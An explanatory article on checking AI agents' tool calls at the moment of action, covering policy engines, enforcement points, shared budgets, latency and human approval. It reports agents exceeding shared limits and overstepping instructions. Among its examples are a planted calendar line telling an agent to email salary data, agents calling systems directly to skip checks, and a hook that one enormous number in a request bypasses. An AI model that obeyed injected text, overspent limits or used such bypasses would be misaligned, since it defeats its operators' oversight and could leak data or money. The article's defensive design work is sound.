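# Checking authority at the moment of action: central policy engines, delay and resilience

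## What does it mean to check authority at the moment of action?

Authorisation is the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what. Many systems check this once, when a person logs in or a program starts up with a set of credentials, and rely on that check for everything that follows. An action-time check tests, just before an action takes effect, whether that action is authorised now. Card payments are a familiar example, since the shop's terminal usually queries the bank about each purchase, however long the customer has held the account.

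Checking authority at the moment of action matters more as companies hand work to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses the next step and carries it out through tool calls. A tool call is an agent's request for an outside system to read, write, send or run something. An enforcement point intercepts the action, and a policy engine, which standards documents call the policy decision point, evaluates the request against written rules and returns a decision. The enforcement point then lets the action through or stops it.

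### Identity, permission and the single action

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder that work on AI agents still cites, distinguishes authentication from authorisation. Authentication means verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, while authorisation means granting that person or program access to certain information. In the tutorial's airline example, a reservations agent may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply, while a boarding agent may also print the full passenger list for his flights. The airline knows who the reservations agent is, but it withholds the list from him because it wants the right level of management to review any police request for it.

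A permission is broader than any one use of it. *Authorization and Governance for AI Agents* (ashwinijwaghmare7, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security community blog, describes a user who asks a finance agent to create a purchase order for 70,000. The user has permission to call the purchasing system, and the agent is technically able to make the call. But the amount is over the threshold (an analyst's limit in the post's sample rules is 50,000), so the order should wait until someone approves it. The question, in the post's words, is "Should this action be executed now, by this agent, for this user", and neither a login nor a general permission answers it.

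*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that when an AI agent's model chooses a tool, it only proposes an action and does not authorize it. It says the system around the model must still establish who is asking, decide whether the action is allowed, and enforce that decision.

In an invented example, a retailer runs customer-service agents that together issue two $400 refunds a minute, or $48,000 an hour. Before each refund, the agent makes 20 tool calls to read the complaint, find the order, look up the payment, consult the delivery record and so on. Authentication establishes that a request comes from one of the retailer's agents. A permission allows those agents to refund up to $500 on recently returned goods. The action-time check determines whether this agent may refund $400 on this order at this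 moment. The answer may depend on whether a colleague has already refunded the order, or whether the retailer suspended the agent ten seconds ago.

### The path of one request

The model produces a tool call to refund $400 on a given order. Before any money moves, the enforcement point holds the call and prepares a query for the policy engine. In this example, the enforcement point sits in front of the payment system, but it can sit elsewhere.

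*Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), an OpenID Foundation standard, defines a common format for that question. It requires a subject, an action and a resource. The subject is the person or program that would act, the action is what it would do, and the resource is what it would act on. An optional context covers circumstances such as the time of day. For the refund, the subject is the agent's identifier, the action is "issue refund" with the amount attached as a property, and the resource is the order.

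The engine then needs facts. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an engine that draws on outside data sources, including systems that track whether the requesting device runs properly patched software and whether it has known vulnerabilities. A refund engine would need the order history and the current list of suspended agents. Some engines keep no such data and rely on the enforcement point to send every relevant attribute with its query. As Gazitt and colleagues acknowledge, this design assumes that the enforcement point sends correct values. If it reports a $400 refund as $40, the engine will apply its rules to the wrong amount.

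The policy engine then returns a decision, which in the standard is either true or false. The decision may include extra information, such as the reason for a refusal or a requirement that the user log in again by a stronger method. An error in evaluating a particular request counts as false. The engine in the Microsoft post can also hold the action for human approval or let it proceed with sensitive data masked. In both designs, the connection that carries the answer needs protection, because anyone able to forge a "true" could release the money. Gazitt and colleagues call this connection the most sensitive one in the architecture and require it to be secured.

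The enforcement point now releases the call to the payment system or stops it, and the system writes a record. The Microsoft post lists the minimum contents of that record: the agent, the user, the action, the resource, the decision with its reason and the policies behind it, the outcome of any approval, and an identifier that links the decision to the tool call that followed. A good record also lets an auditor repeat the evaluation. For this reason, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, insist that policies be deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same output. If a rule relied on a language model whose answers varied, nobody could later confirm that a refusal was correct.

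Checking authority is worth little if an agent can bypass the check. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish voluntary compliance, in which the agent calls the policy engine and might skip the call, from enforced compliance, in which no action can run without being checked. Only enforced compliance gives a verifiable guarantee, and even that assumes the agent's environment offers no way to act without the check. An agent that can write and run code might call the payment system directly, which Kaptein and colleagues list as an open problem.

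### Complete mediation

The principle behind the request path is complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." It is one of eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial. According to Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* (2012), the tutorial grew out of a list of five principles that Saltzer drew up in 1974 from his experience with Multics, an early system on which many users shared one computer. Saltzer and Schroeder meant complete mediation to apply not only in normal running but also during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when engineers are most tempted to switch controls off. It also requires a foolproof way of identifying where each request comes from.

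A system can save time by remembering the result of an earlier authority check. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted designers to examine any proposal to do this sceptically, and to make sure that a change in authority systematically updates whatever the system has remembered. Today, an answer from the policy engine that the system stores and reuses for a set time is called a cached decision. Suppose the retailer's enforcement point stores a nine o'clock approval for all its refund agents and reuses it for an hour. At five past nine the retailer discovers a fault and suspends the agents. The stored approval remains valid until ten, and in those 55 minutes the agents can issue 110 more refunds, worth $44,000. The time between withdrawing a permission and the last moment it can be used is called the revocation lag.

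Saltzer and Schroeder offered their design principles, including complete mediation, as warnings rather than absolute rules. They thought that breaking one was a symptom of possible trouble, and that the design should then be reviewed carefully to make sure the trouble is accounted for or unimportant. Practice has been looser than that. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that some of the eight principles, such as giving each program the least privilege it needs, had become staples of the profession, while complete mediation had "failed to thrive". A plausible reason is that complete mediation adds a little work to every action for as long as the system runs, whereas a least-privilege rule takes effort when someone writes it.

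### Why an earlier check is not enough

Rose and colleagues compare the older style of network security to an airport, where passengers pass one checkpoint and are then trusted throughout the departure area. The zero trust approach, which drops the idea that being inside a network earns trust, tries to make that area as small as possible by moving the check closer to the resource it protects. A successful login should not make every later request valid. Yet their guidance does not require complete mediation, in which every access is checked. Access is granted per session, and the evaluation behind a given transaction may have happened only "sometime recently". Whether that evaluation still holds depends on how long ago it happened and what has changed since.

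The permission itself can change after a user logs in. Saltzer and Schroeder considered an owner who withdraws a user's access to a file while the user has it open. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realised that the file is sensitive, but cutting off access at once may badly disrupt the user's work. A system that checks authority only at login in effect always lets the user carry on.

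The facts behind a permission can also change while the permission stays the same. When a task finishes, a user gives new instructions or a document becomes more sensitive, authority that was right at the start can become too broad. Surapani and colleagues call this authorisation decay, and note that a call that is valid as the first step of a task may be invalid as the fiftieth. Expiry dates on credentials help only in part, because a credential can remain valid after the job that justified it has ended. They give the example of a user who cancels while an agent is booking a flight. The agent's authority to charge the card should end immediately, but they found no standard mechanism in the literature for withdrawing it in the middle of a task. The refund agents run the same risk on a smaller scale. An order that had no refund against it at the third tool call may have one by the twentieth,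 and a human approval can also remain in force after the facts it was based on have changed.

These two reasons apply to any software. A third applies to AI agents, because nobody knows in advance what they will do. A conventional program calls a fixed series of services, which a reviewer can approve before it runs. An agent picks each step based on what it has just read, so the same task may produce different steps on different runs. Kaptein and colleagues report seeing anything from a handful of steps to thousands. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asks how to apply least privilege to an agent when its required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". The usual response is to grant broad permissions at the start, which then stay in place for steps that no one foresaw.

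Surapani and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a user asks an agent to summarise the week's meetings, and the system grants it permission to read the calendar. One invitation contains a line asking for the user's salary details to be sent to an outside email address. The agent treats this as an instruction and proposes to fetch the salary record and then send the email. The enforcement point blocks both calls because the task did not include using the personnel system or sending email, and because the request came from untrusted text. It can do this without recognising the line as an attack. If the agent had started the day with general access to email and personnel data, as an office assistant easily might, a check at login would have found nothing wrong.

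Some violations only become apparent across several actions. Reading a customer database and sending an email are each harmless alone, but doing one after the other may leak data. A rule about such a sequence cannot be checked at login, because the agent has not yet acted. Kaptein and colleagues therefore define a policy as a function that takes the agent, the steps it has taken so far, the action it now proposes, and shared facts about what other agents have done, and returns the probability that the proposed action breaks the policy. Conventional access control is the special case that considers only the agent and the type of action. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so it does not establish how well such policies perform in practice.

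In a post that draws on public comments about its concept paper, NIST says that many of the difficulties with agents have troubled identity management for decades. That seems right for withdrawn permissions and changed facts, which Saltzer and Schroeder would have recognised. The older tools are less suited to agents' unpredictable choice of steps.

### Preventing and detecting

A policy engine can also evaluate actions after they have run, by reading the logs. Kaptein and colleagues treat the choice between checking before and checking after as the most consequential one in building such a system. Checking a proposed action beforehand can prevent a violation, while checking afterwards can only detect it, raise an alarm and inform future rules. They regard later review as a fallback, but it is sometimes the only option, for instance when an organisation rents agents from a supplier that shares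 logs but offers no way to intercept actions.

Saltzer and Schroeder considered recording as a substitute for prevention and found that it suits a few situations well. A general who learns that the enemy has seen a battle plan can draw up another, which makes the stolen one worthless. They thought recording less dependable in computer systems, because an intruder may be able to erase the traces. Even if the records are intact, a retailer that reviews its agents' refunds every night may learn of a faulty rule after as much as a day of payments, and must then try to recover the money from customers.

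Reviewing actions afterwards does have one advantage, which is that reviewers can look at many requests together. Ten refunds to ten accounts that turn out to share an address may each pass a check at the time and look suspicious only as a group. An engine that checks actions in advance also produces an audit trail that reviewers can use.

### Three aims in conflict

If the engine has crashed or the network is down, the enforcement point can't get a decision. A fail-closed system then refuses the action, while a fail-open system allows it.

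Rose and colleagues briefly mention the competing demands: designers should shrink the zone of unexamined trust while keeping services available and delays small. An organisation wants one consistent authority over what its agents may do, little delay, and continued operation when parts fail, but the retailer cannot fully achieve all three. If every agent must query one engine before every tool call, a suspension reaches all of them at once. However, the customer waits through 20 checks for a refund, and if the engine fails, either refunds stop or $800 a minute goes out unchecked. Local checks against a copy of the rules beside each agent would be faster and would continue if the central engine failed, but they could keep approving refunds under a permission the retailer has already withdrawn.

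## Why evaluate policy in one central place?

If the retailer keeps a copy of its refund rules beside each agent, lowering the limit from $500 to $300 means changing every copy. An agent whose copy misses the update will keep paying $400 refunds, perhaps until someone compares the accounts. A central policy engine avoids this by holding the only authoritative copy. InfoQ's *Building a Least-Privilege AI Agent Gateway for Infrastructure Automation* describes a gateway between AI agents and a company's servers. The gateway's rules sit in a separate engine, Open Policy Agent (OPA), so engineers can change a rule without redeploying the gateway. Kaptein and colleagues note that a change to a central policy reaches all agents at once. They also want the log to record the policy version in force at each step, so that an auditor can judge an old decision by the rules that applied at the time.

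Suspending an agent works the same way. The retailer marks the agent as suspended in one place, and the engine refuses its next query unless an enforcement point is still reusing a cached decision.

Because the engine receives a query about every action, it can also keep a single log, which many companies lack. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. A central log only partly solves this problem, since it can include the sponsor's name only if the enforcement point sends it with the query. The log is also sensitive. Kaptein and colleagues suggest giving auditors broad access to the decisions while restricting access to the data that the agents read and wrote.

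When rules are kept in one place, a mistake spreads as easily as a correction. The InfoQ article describes a rule that permits deployments only between 09:00 and 17:00 UTC, but its sample code uses New York time, which is four or five hours behind UTC. In a central engine, that error would shift the permitted hours for every agent in the company.

Rules evaluated in one engine can also interfere with one another. Kaptein and colleagues' engine combines the policies' probabilities of violation as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, which is the chance of breaking at least one policy if the policies are independent. Ten policies that each return 0.05 produce a combined score of 0.40, which might block an action that no single policy would have blocked. Kaptein and colleagues therefore recommend running a new policy in logging-only mode before enforcing it.

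### Writing, evaluating and enforcing

"Centralising" can refer to writing the rules, evaluating requests against them, or enforcing the decisions, and a company can centralise any one of these without the others. If a security team writes the rules and sends copies to a checker beside each agent, only the writing is central. The company then has one official version of its policy, but a suspension takes effect only when the new copies arrive, and each checker has information only about its own agent.

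A company can evaluate policy centrally while enforcing it in many places by having one engine answer queries from many enforcement points. This gives the company a common log and a shared view, but each enforcement point must still describe the action correctly and obey the answer. The company can also route every call through one gateway and let each team write its own rules there. Agents would find that gateway hard to bypass, but the teams' rules might contradict one another.

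Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, describe a gateway at PayPal that applies company policy to traffic between internal teams and several vendors' language models. The gateway shows that a large company can enforce policy centrally in production, at least for traffic to models.

Carrying out the action is a separate step. In the InfoQ design, short-lived programs in each region change nearby servers, and a central policy determines where those programs may run.

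### Which rules need a shared view

A policy in Kaptein and colleagues' framework can use four inputs, and only the shared facts about other agents require a view beyond the current task. Their paper lists eight sample policies, three of which use only the agent as input. One requires the agent to have a documented purpose, risk class and owner, another compares its current definition with the one the company registered, and the third limits its working hours. The engine can check these three policies when a task starts and reject the agent before it takes a step.

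Checking agents only once saves work, but it has the same weakness as a login check, because conditions can change afterwards. An agent that starts at 4:55 can still be running at 7:00, and one that can write code may alter itself after its definition has been approved.

The other five policies need a check at each step. Three of them depend on what happened earlier in the same task. An agent must run a classification step before it touches personal data, a high-risk agent needs human approval before it acts outside the organisation, and no task may exceed a set number of steps. The engine can keep a short summary of each task, including the step count and whether a person has approved, instead of rereading the whole history. A checker beside the agent could keep the same summary.

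Only two of the eight use the shared facts. One scores any attempt to send data outside according to the most sensitive data the task has touched. As Kaptein and colleagues describe it, the engine records that level separately for each task, so a local checker that followed the whole task could probably do the scoring too. The other is an information barrier, such as the one between a bank's advisers and its traders. An advisory agent might read about a pending deal and then delegate work to a trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, so detecting the breach requires looking at both agents' actions together.

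On this list, the need for a shared view is narrow, and Kaptein and colleagues expect most policies not to depend on shared facts. Peng and Wu (2026) treat the need as much more important in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*. They point out that a refund rule may depend on the customer's recent refunds and on whether anyone has already reimbursed the order, while a booking rule depends on the remaining seats and a cloud-computing rule on the remaining quota. The two positions are compatible because the need depends on what the agents do. Rules about money or stock often depend on other agents' behaviour, though rules about who may read a document seldom do.

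### A daily limit on refunds

Suppose the retailer caps refunds at $400,000 a day across 20 agents, which allows 1,000 refunds of $400. The agents have already paid 999 that day, about 50 each, when two customers ask two different agents for $400. Each agent has its own checker, which records only that agent's refunds, roughly $20,000 so far. Neither checker can tell that the cap leaves room for only one more refund, so both approve, and the total reaches $400,400.

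Better local rules cannot protect a shared budget if each agent checks only its own spending. Heng (2026) proves in *Global Coherence* that two agents can make payments that are each valid from the same starting point but together break the limit. For example, if the budget is 10, two agents can each pay out 6 and pass their own checks. Preventing this requires either one ledger that checks the total before each payment or a separate quota for each agent. Quotas reduce flexibility somewhat because one agent cannot use another's unspent share.

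Agents that respond to the same event can overspend together even when each order passes its own check. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) gives the example of fifty purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000, in a company that tolerates $250,000 of exposure a day. A supplier's price alert gives all of them a reason to buy at once. With separate checks on each order, they overdraw the shared limit by a factor of 2.4, while a shared ledger keeps them within it.

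A central engine does not solve the problem by itself. In a common arrangement, the application looks up the day's total, sends it to the engine with the request, receives approval, makes the payment and then updates the total. Two requests can both carry the same total of $399,600, and the engine will correctly approve each on the facts it received. Peng and Wu call this stale authorisation. They tested for it with 256 operations competing for limited budgets. Methods that protected the total between the check and the payment allowed exactly 50 operations. Cedar, a policy engine that received the total as part of each request, allowed about 81 on average. The fault lay in the surrounding arrangement, which left a gap between Cedar's decision and the update.

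Peng and Wu's own system, MasuGate, closes the gap by making other operations on the same budget wait while it checks and records a payment. Operations on other budgets continue. The guarantee holds only if every change to the total passes through the system, so MasuGate would miss a refund that a manager entered directly in the database.

Showing agents the running total works less well than enforcing the limit in the software around them. Heng gave a team of three agents a task with a shared limit of 20 commands. The team exceeded the limit in all five runs without a live count, and in four of five when the agents could see one. When the software kept the count and blocked the 21st command, no run went over. Five runs of one task are little evidence about how often agents exceed limits, but the last result follows from the design, since the agents could not run another command.

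Information is harder to add up than money. An assistant with access to a calendar, a location history and an inbox may work out something that none of them reveals alone. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism in the literature that uses an agent's task to limit what it may learn in total, and they rate this the least satisfied of their seven requirements. A central engine would have a record of every query, but there is no agreed way to add up what the answers reveal.

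### Where enforcement points sit

The engine can use only what the enforcement point sends, which depends on where that point sits. Surapani and colleagues distinguish six placements.

| Placement | What it can examine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Guard next to the model | The tool's name and the arguments of the call | An agent can avoid it by calling the tool another way |
| Guard in the software that runs the agent | The task, its earlier steps and any sub-agents | It works only within one agent framework |
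| Wrapper around a tool | The tool and its arguments | It misses hidden side effects |
| Gateway or tool server | The object, the operation and the details in the credential | It may lack the task and any sign that untrusted text prompted the call |
| Sandbox or operating system | Files, network connections and running programs | It cannot tell whether a business action suits the task |
| The service that performs the action | The resource and the operation | It often has only the identity of the credential's holder |

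Their main finding is that moving an enforcement point from the model towards the resource gives it more power to block but less of the task's context. A guard in the software that runs the refund agent has access to the customer's complaint, so it could stop a refund prompted by a line of planted text, but an agent that reached the payment system by another route would bypass it. The payment system can refuse any refund, whatever the route, but its only basis for deciding may be a credential that all the agents share.

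Surapani and colleagues recommend several layers, with each placement checking what it can check best. That advice makes sense, and it means a company with one policy engine will probably have several enforcement points, each describing the same action in its own way.

### One policy behind four enforcement points

Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, tested whether a policy keeps its meaning in such an arrangement. Shaw's own system, Oathpost, has one policy engine and four kinds of enforcement point. A wrapper surrounds each tool inside the agent's program. A gateway sits in front of servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. A web proxy covers agents whose code the operator does not control, and coding agents run a small program called a hook before each tool call. The engine evaluates every request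 with two separate implementations of the rules and returns no decision if they disagree about which rules the request breaks.

Shaw prepared 1,540 test requests, most of them generated to include awkward inputs such as huge numbers and unusual spellings of network addresses. Whenever the gateway, proxy or hook could carry a request and obtain a decision, the outcome matched the wrapper's, which served as the baseline, including the verdict on each rule. This held for all 1,865 comparisons in each run, and the log contained exactly one matching entry per call.

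Five requests received no decision, all of them sent through the hook. Each contained a whole number with a magnitude of at least 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion). Before querying the engine, the hook measures a request's size by writing it out with a software package that rejects such numbers. The hook handled the resulting error as if the request were too large, so it never sent the query. The same requests reached the engine through the other routes, and the engine refused them.

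In a fail-closed session, the hook refused the call but left no record of a decision. In a fail-open session, which is Oathpost's default even for roles that are supposed to enforce policy, the hook returned no verdict and only added one to a count of missing evidence. Whether the call then ran depended on the coding agent's own permission settings. An agent could therefore avoid a policy decision on any call by adding one enormous number to it.

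Five failures in 1,540 requests is weaker evidence of consistency than it appears, because the comparisons leave out every request that an enforcement point could not carry. Of the 1,540, the hook could not carry 1,188 (77%), the MCP gateway 1,195 and the proxy 367. Many of these cases result from how Shaw configured the tests, but limits of the enforcement points themselves account for 331 at the hook, 317 at the gateway and all 367 at the proxy. For instance, an ordinary web request has no field for the chain of delegation behind it.

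Missing information can disable a rule. If a policy restricts where an agent may send data and a request doesn't include a destination, Oathpost's engine marks the rule as not applicable and allows the call. A company could write a list of approved destinations, see it enforced at the web proxy, and still have no control over destinations at an MCP gateway that doesn't supply them. The log would show that the rule did not apply, but someone would have to check it to notice.

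Comparing decisions does not always reveal that a request lost information on its way to the engine. When Shaw deliberately removed the arguments from requests, the decision stayed the same in 97 of 217 cases, and only a comparison with the original request exposed the fault. This fault is harmless until someone writes a rule that depends on the missing argument.

Shaw built the system, the tests and the injected faults, and used synthetic requests, so the counts may not carry over to other products. But any company with several enforcement points probably faces the same underlying difficulty, because it has to translate different kinds of call into one format.

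Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, treat that translation as part of authorisation. In their example, a company guards the dialog box an agent uses to grant access to a code repository but overlooks a typed command with the same effect. Even if both routes query the same engine, an agent might get approval through one and use it on the other, where the default settings differ. Their design translates each request into a common description of its effect, including who is acting, on what, for whom and in what quantity. If the retailer's payment system counts in cents when programs call it and in dollars on its web page, the engine should receive the same $400 from both. The design then ties the approval to one route and checks again as the action takes effect. Zhu and Wang's proofs cover only the routes the company has listed.

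A central engine with deterministic rules returns the same decision for the same query as long as the shared facts stay the same. But centralising does not guarantee consistency, because the enforcement points determine whether two routes to the same refund produce the same query and whether the decision is carried out. Shaw proposes listing, before deployment, the enforcement points where each rule can take effect. Such a list might show the retailer that its daily cap covers refunds through the payment gateway but not those that an agent makes by clicking through the staff website.

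## How long does a check take?

An action-time check can take a few millionths of a second, or it can hold an action for ten minutes while a person decides. The delay on one tool call is roughly a sum of six parts:

delay = standard form + network trip + facts + rules + record + judgement

The first five parts are the steps of the request path: putting the call into a standard form, sending it to the engine and getting the decision back, fetching facts, testing the rules, and logging the result. A few requests also need a judgement from a language model or a person. Some of these parts can take almost no time. Running the engine inside the agent's own program removes the network trip. Logging adds no delay if the engine answers first, but a crash before it writes the record would then lose that record.

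*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) times three of the parts separately. The system it describes, also called Faramesh, holds each of an agent's actions until it has decided whether to allow it. It converts requests to a standard form because agents write the same request in different ways. In Fatmi's example, three requests to send one email differ in the order of their fields, a stray space and an empty extra field, and Faramesh converts all three to identical text. On an ordinary developer's computer with 256 policies loaded, the median times were 0.42 milliseconds (ms, thousandths of a second) for this conversion, 0.94 ms for evaluating the rules and 0.71 ms for writing the record. The whole decision had a median of 2.24 ms, slightly more than their sum, because medians, unlike averages, need not add up. Evaluating the rules accounted for less than half of the delay, even with no network trip.

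The delay breaks down differently for a hosted engine. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, a cloud service that answered with a median delay of 53 ms in tests of 1,000 requests each. Looking up the agent's "passport", a signed file that lists what the agent may do, took about 20 ms. Checking the rules took 15 ms, signing the decision so that an auditor can verify it later took 10 ms, and handling the web request took about 8 ms. After answering, the service took another 9 ms to write its log.

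Uchibeke, who founded the company behind the service, timed only the server's work, so the 53 ms excludes the round trip between agent and server. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so an engine 5,500 km away, roughly the distance from New York to London, would add at least 55 ms and more than double the delay. Running the check on the agent's own machine avoids that trip but can add other delays. Uchibeke's local version had a median of 174 ms, more than three times the cloud figure, because launching a separate Python process added time.

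### Timing the rules alone

The lowest published figures come from tests that time little more than the comparison of a request with fixed rules. Aravind (2026), in *AgentWall*, tested a program that sits between an agent and the computer it runs on. Across 14 tool calls on a Mac, using the default policy, the mean delay was 0.198 ms and the maximum was 0.745 ms. The paper also gives 0.745 ms as the 95th percentile, which with 14 calls is the slowest one. In two of the tests, the program correctly flagged a call for human approval, after 0.271 and 0.177 ms. Those times don't include the wait for the person's answer.

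Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, reports even shorter times, between 0.006 and 0.030 ms per decision, and compares them with Uchibeke's 53 ms. The comparison is unfair to the cloud service because Kodathala's timings appear to leave out network delay. Kodathala designed aiAuthZ to run on a separate machine that the agent cannot tamper with, so each check in real use would include a network trip. The timings also seem to come only from calls that the system refused because the caller had the wrong role. The system tests the role first, and a call that passed would then go through tests of its arguments and of how often the agent had used the tool.

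Kodathala describes each aiAuthZ decision as including two encrypted database writes, yet the recording step in Fatmi's test took more than 20 times as long as aiAuthZ's slowest complete decision. A write to disk is unlikely to finish in a few thousandths of a millisecond. aiAuthZ's timings may cover only the evaluation of the rules, or they may include writes that the system was still holding in memory.

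Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, measured average delays of roughly 5 to 15 microseconds (millionths of a second) over 20,000 runs against 32 rules. In every configuration, 99 of 100 decisions took under 20 microseconds. Tallam varied the length of the delegation chain, the series of people and agents through which an agent received its authority. Chains of 16 took longest, but a chain of one was slower than a chain of eight, which suggests that some of the variation is noise. The test program simulated the agent and the systems that would carry out each decision. Tallam expects the delay from those systems to matter most in a full deployment.

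These figures can't be ranked because each measurement started and stopped at different points. Evaluating the rules alone takes 15 ms in Uchibeke's breakdown, while Tallam's whole decision averages at most about 0.015 ms. The thousandfold gap could come from the hardware, the rules, the programming language or what each researcher counted as evaluation. The small figures do show that a computer can compare a request with a few dozen fixed rules in almost no time. To know its own delay, a company has to measure from the moment an agent proposes a call to the moment the enforcement point releases it, over its own network and with its own logging switched on.

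### What a model's judgement adds

Fixed rules are fast partly because they examine so little. In *LatentRiskBench*, Cong, He and colleagues (2026) studied violations that depend on what an agent did earlier. They wrote 100 risky workflows and paired each with a harmless one that ends in the same action. For example, publishing a product update is a violation unless a reviewer has approved it. They then timed four kinds of check on the same cases in the same computing environment, so these delays can be compared with one another, unlike the earlier ones.

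| Check | Median delay | Estimated cost per action | History-dependent violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules applied to the agent's earlier steps | 31 ms | under $0.0001 | 92% |
| Llama Guard 3, a model that screens text for harmful content | 96 ms | $0.0002 | 100% |
| GuardAgent, an AI agent that reasons about another agent's steps | 510 ms | $0.0032 | 39% |
| An auditor model that first works out the state of the workflow | 430 ms | $0.0028 | 4% |

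The slower checks caught far more violations, but the comparison in the table favors the auditor. Cong and colleagues built the auditor and also used it to score the other three, though it agreed closely with human labels. They also wrote the cases so that the final action would look innocent, and a check that saw only that action caught just 9% of the violations. Looking at the history probably helps less in ordinary work. In their audit of four weeks of activity by a real marketing agent, it raised the detection rate by 49 percentage points, compared with 87 points on the written cases.

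That audit took a median of 430 ms per action, and one action in 20 took 1.9 seconds or longer. Cong and colleagues ran it on logs of finished work, so it never delayed a live agent. A company that put the same auditor in the path of every tool call would also have to allow for network problems and busy periods at the model's supplier.

Designers can save time by reserving slow reasoning for doubtful cases. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a design for Anthropic's coding agent. A model first gives a yes or no on whether to block an action, and it reasons at length only about the actions it has flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the quick stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the slower stage reduced that to 0.4%. But the slower stage also let through more actions that should have been stopped. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped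 its instructions, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. Claude Code skips this check for many actions, including reading files and editing those inside the user's project. It exempts the edits partly because users can review them through version control.

### Twenty calls in a row

If each of the 20 checks before a refund takes 0.2 ms, close to AgentWall's average, they add 4 ms to the job. At 50 ms each, close to Uchibeke's cloud figure, they add one second. If a model does the checks and takes two seconds over each, they add 40 seconds. If one call waits ten minutes for a person's approval, that adds as much delay as 300 of the model's checks.

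The job is slow even without checks. The model calls in Kodathala's tests took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds, so an agent that consults its model once before each of 20 steps would need between 22 and 250 seconds. Adding one second of checks to the whole job would make little difference, but adding 40 would nearly triple the shortest time. Whether the customer minds the delay depends on the action. These totals assume that the calls run one after another. If the agent looks up the order, the payment and the delivery record at the same time, their checks overlap, and the agent waits only for the slowest.

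Average delays can mislead when a job contains many checks. If 1% of checks are slow, the probability that all 20 checks in a job are fast is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, so about 18% of jobs include at least one slow check. With Cong and colleagues' auditor, 5% of checks took 1.9 seconds or more, and by the same calculation 64% of 20-call jobs would include one. In Anthropic's two-stage design, if all 20 calls were harmless and went to the model, and each had an 8.5% chance of being flagged, 83% of jobs would go through the slower stage at least once.

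The effect of this depends on how much slower the slow checks are than typical ones. The 99th-percentile latency of Uchibeke's cloud service, the delay that 99 of 100 requests do not exceed, was at most 77 ms. Such a check would delay a job by only 24 ms more than the median check. With the auditor, a slow check takes about a second and a half longer than a typical one.

The calculation also treats slow checks as independent of one another. In practice they probably cluster, because a busy engine or a faulty network slows many requests at once. Fewer than 18% of jobs would then have a slow check, but some of those jobs might have several in a row.

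### Waiting for a busy engine

The sum at the start of this section assumes that the engine begins work on each request immediately. When other requests have arrived first, there is a seventh part, the time spent in line. Queueing theory offers a simple formula for an engine that handles one request at a time, if requests arrive at random and the time each one needs varies randomly too:

average delay = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrival rate)

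In Fatmi's test, one copy of Faramesh sustained 7,800 actions a minute, or 130 a second, which is about 7.7 ms each. Putting that capacity into the formula gives an average delay, including the wait, of about 15 ms at 65 requests a second, which is half of capacity. The average rises to 77 ms at 90% of capacity and about 770 ms at 99%. The increase is all waiting time, because random arrivals come in bunches and an engine with little spare time is still clearing one bunch when the next arrives. If requests keep arriving faster than the engine can handle them, the line grows until the traffic falls or callers give up.

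The retailer is far below this limit. Two refunds a minute at 20 calls each make 40 checks a minute, about half a percent of what one copy can handle. But a central engine serves the whole company, and about 175 teams of agents that size would bring one copy to 90% of its capacity. Bursts also cause delay. If fifty purchasing agents respond to the same price alert at the same instant, the last waits about 385 ms for its decision, even if the engine was idle just before.

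Adding copies of the engine raises capacity for most rules. It helps less with a shared limit, such as the retailer's daily cap on refunds, because payments that draw on the same total still have to go through one at a time. Published tests provide little evidence about heavy traffic. Uchibeke tested about 1,000 simultaneous evaluations and acknowledges that 10,000 a second, which a large company might need, would require a separate test.

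### Asking a person

Human approval is the slowest check, and almost all of the delay comes from the person. In one of Fatmi's tests, 500 requests waited for the same human decision. Once the decision arrived, it reached half of them within 2.1 ms and 95% within 8.4 ms.

Human approval also creates queues. If someone had to approve every tool call by the retailer's agents, they would have to make a decision every 1.5 seconds. Approving only the refunds would be more manageable, but a reviewer who needs 30 seconds for each would have no spare time, and the queue would keep growing. If each refund waited ten minutes for approval, about 20 would be pending at any moment. Other agents work much faster. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, writes that agents can make hundreds of tool calls a minute, and that people asked to review at that pace start to approve without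 looking or stop reviewing altogether.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask its user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In its account of how it built auto mode, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) puts the figure at 97% by August 2026. Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, 5% of active users of the command-line version had a rule that allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same thing. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. OpenAI, which makes the rival coding agent Codex, found that a "sizable minority" of users in its internal traffic allowed every command beginning with "python".

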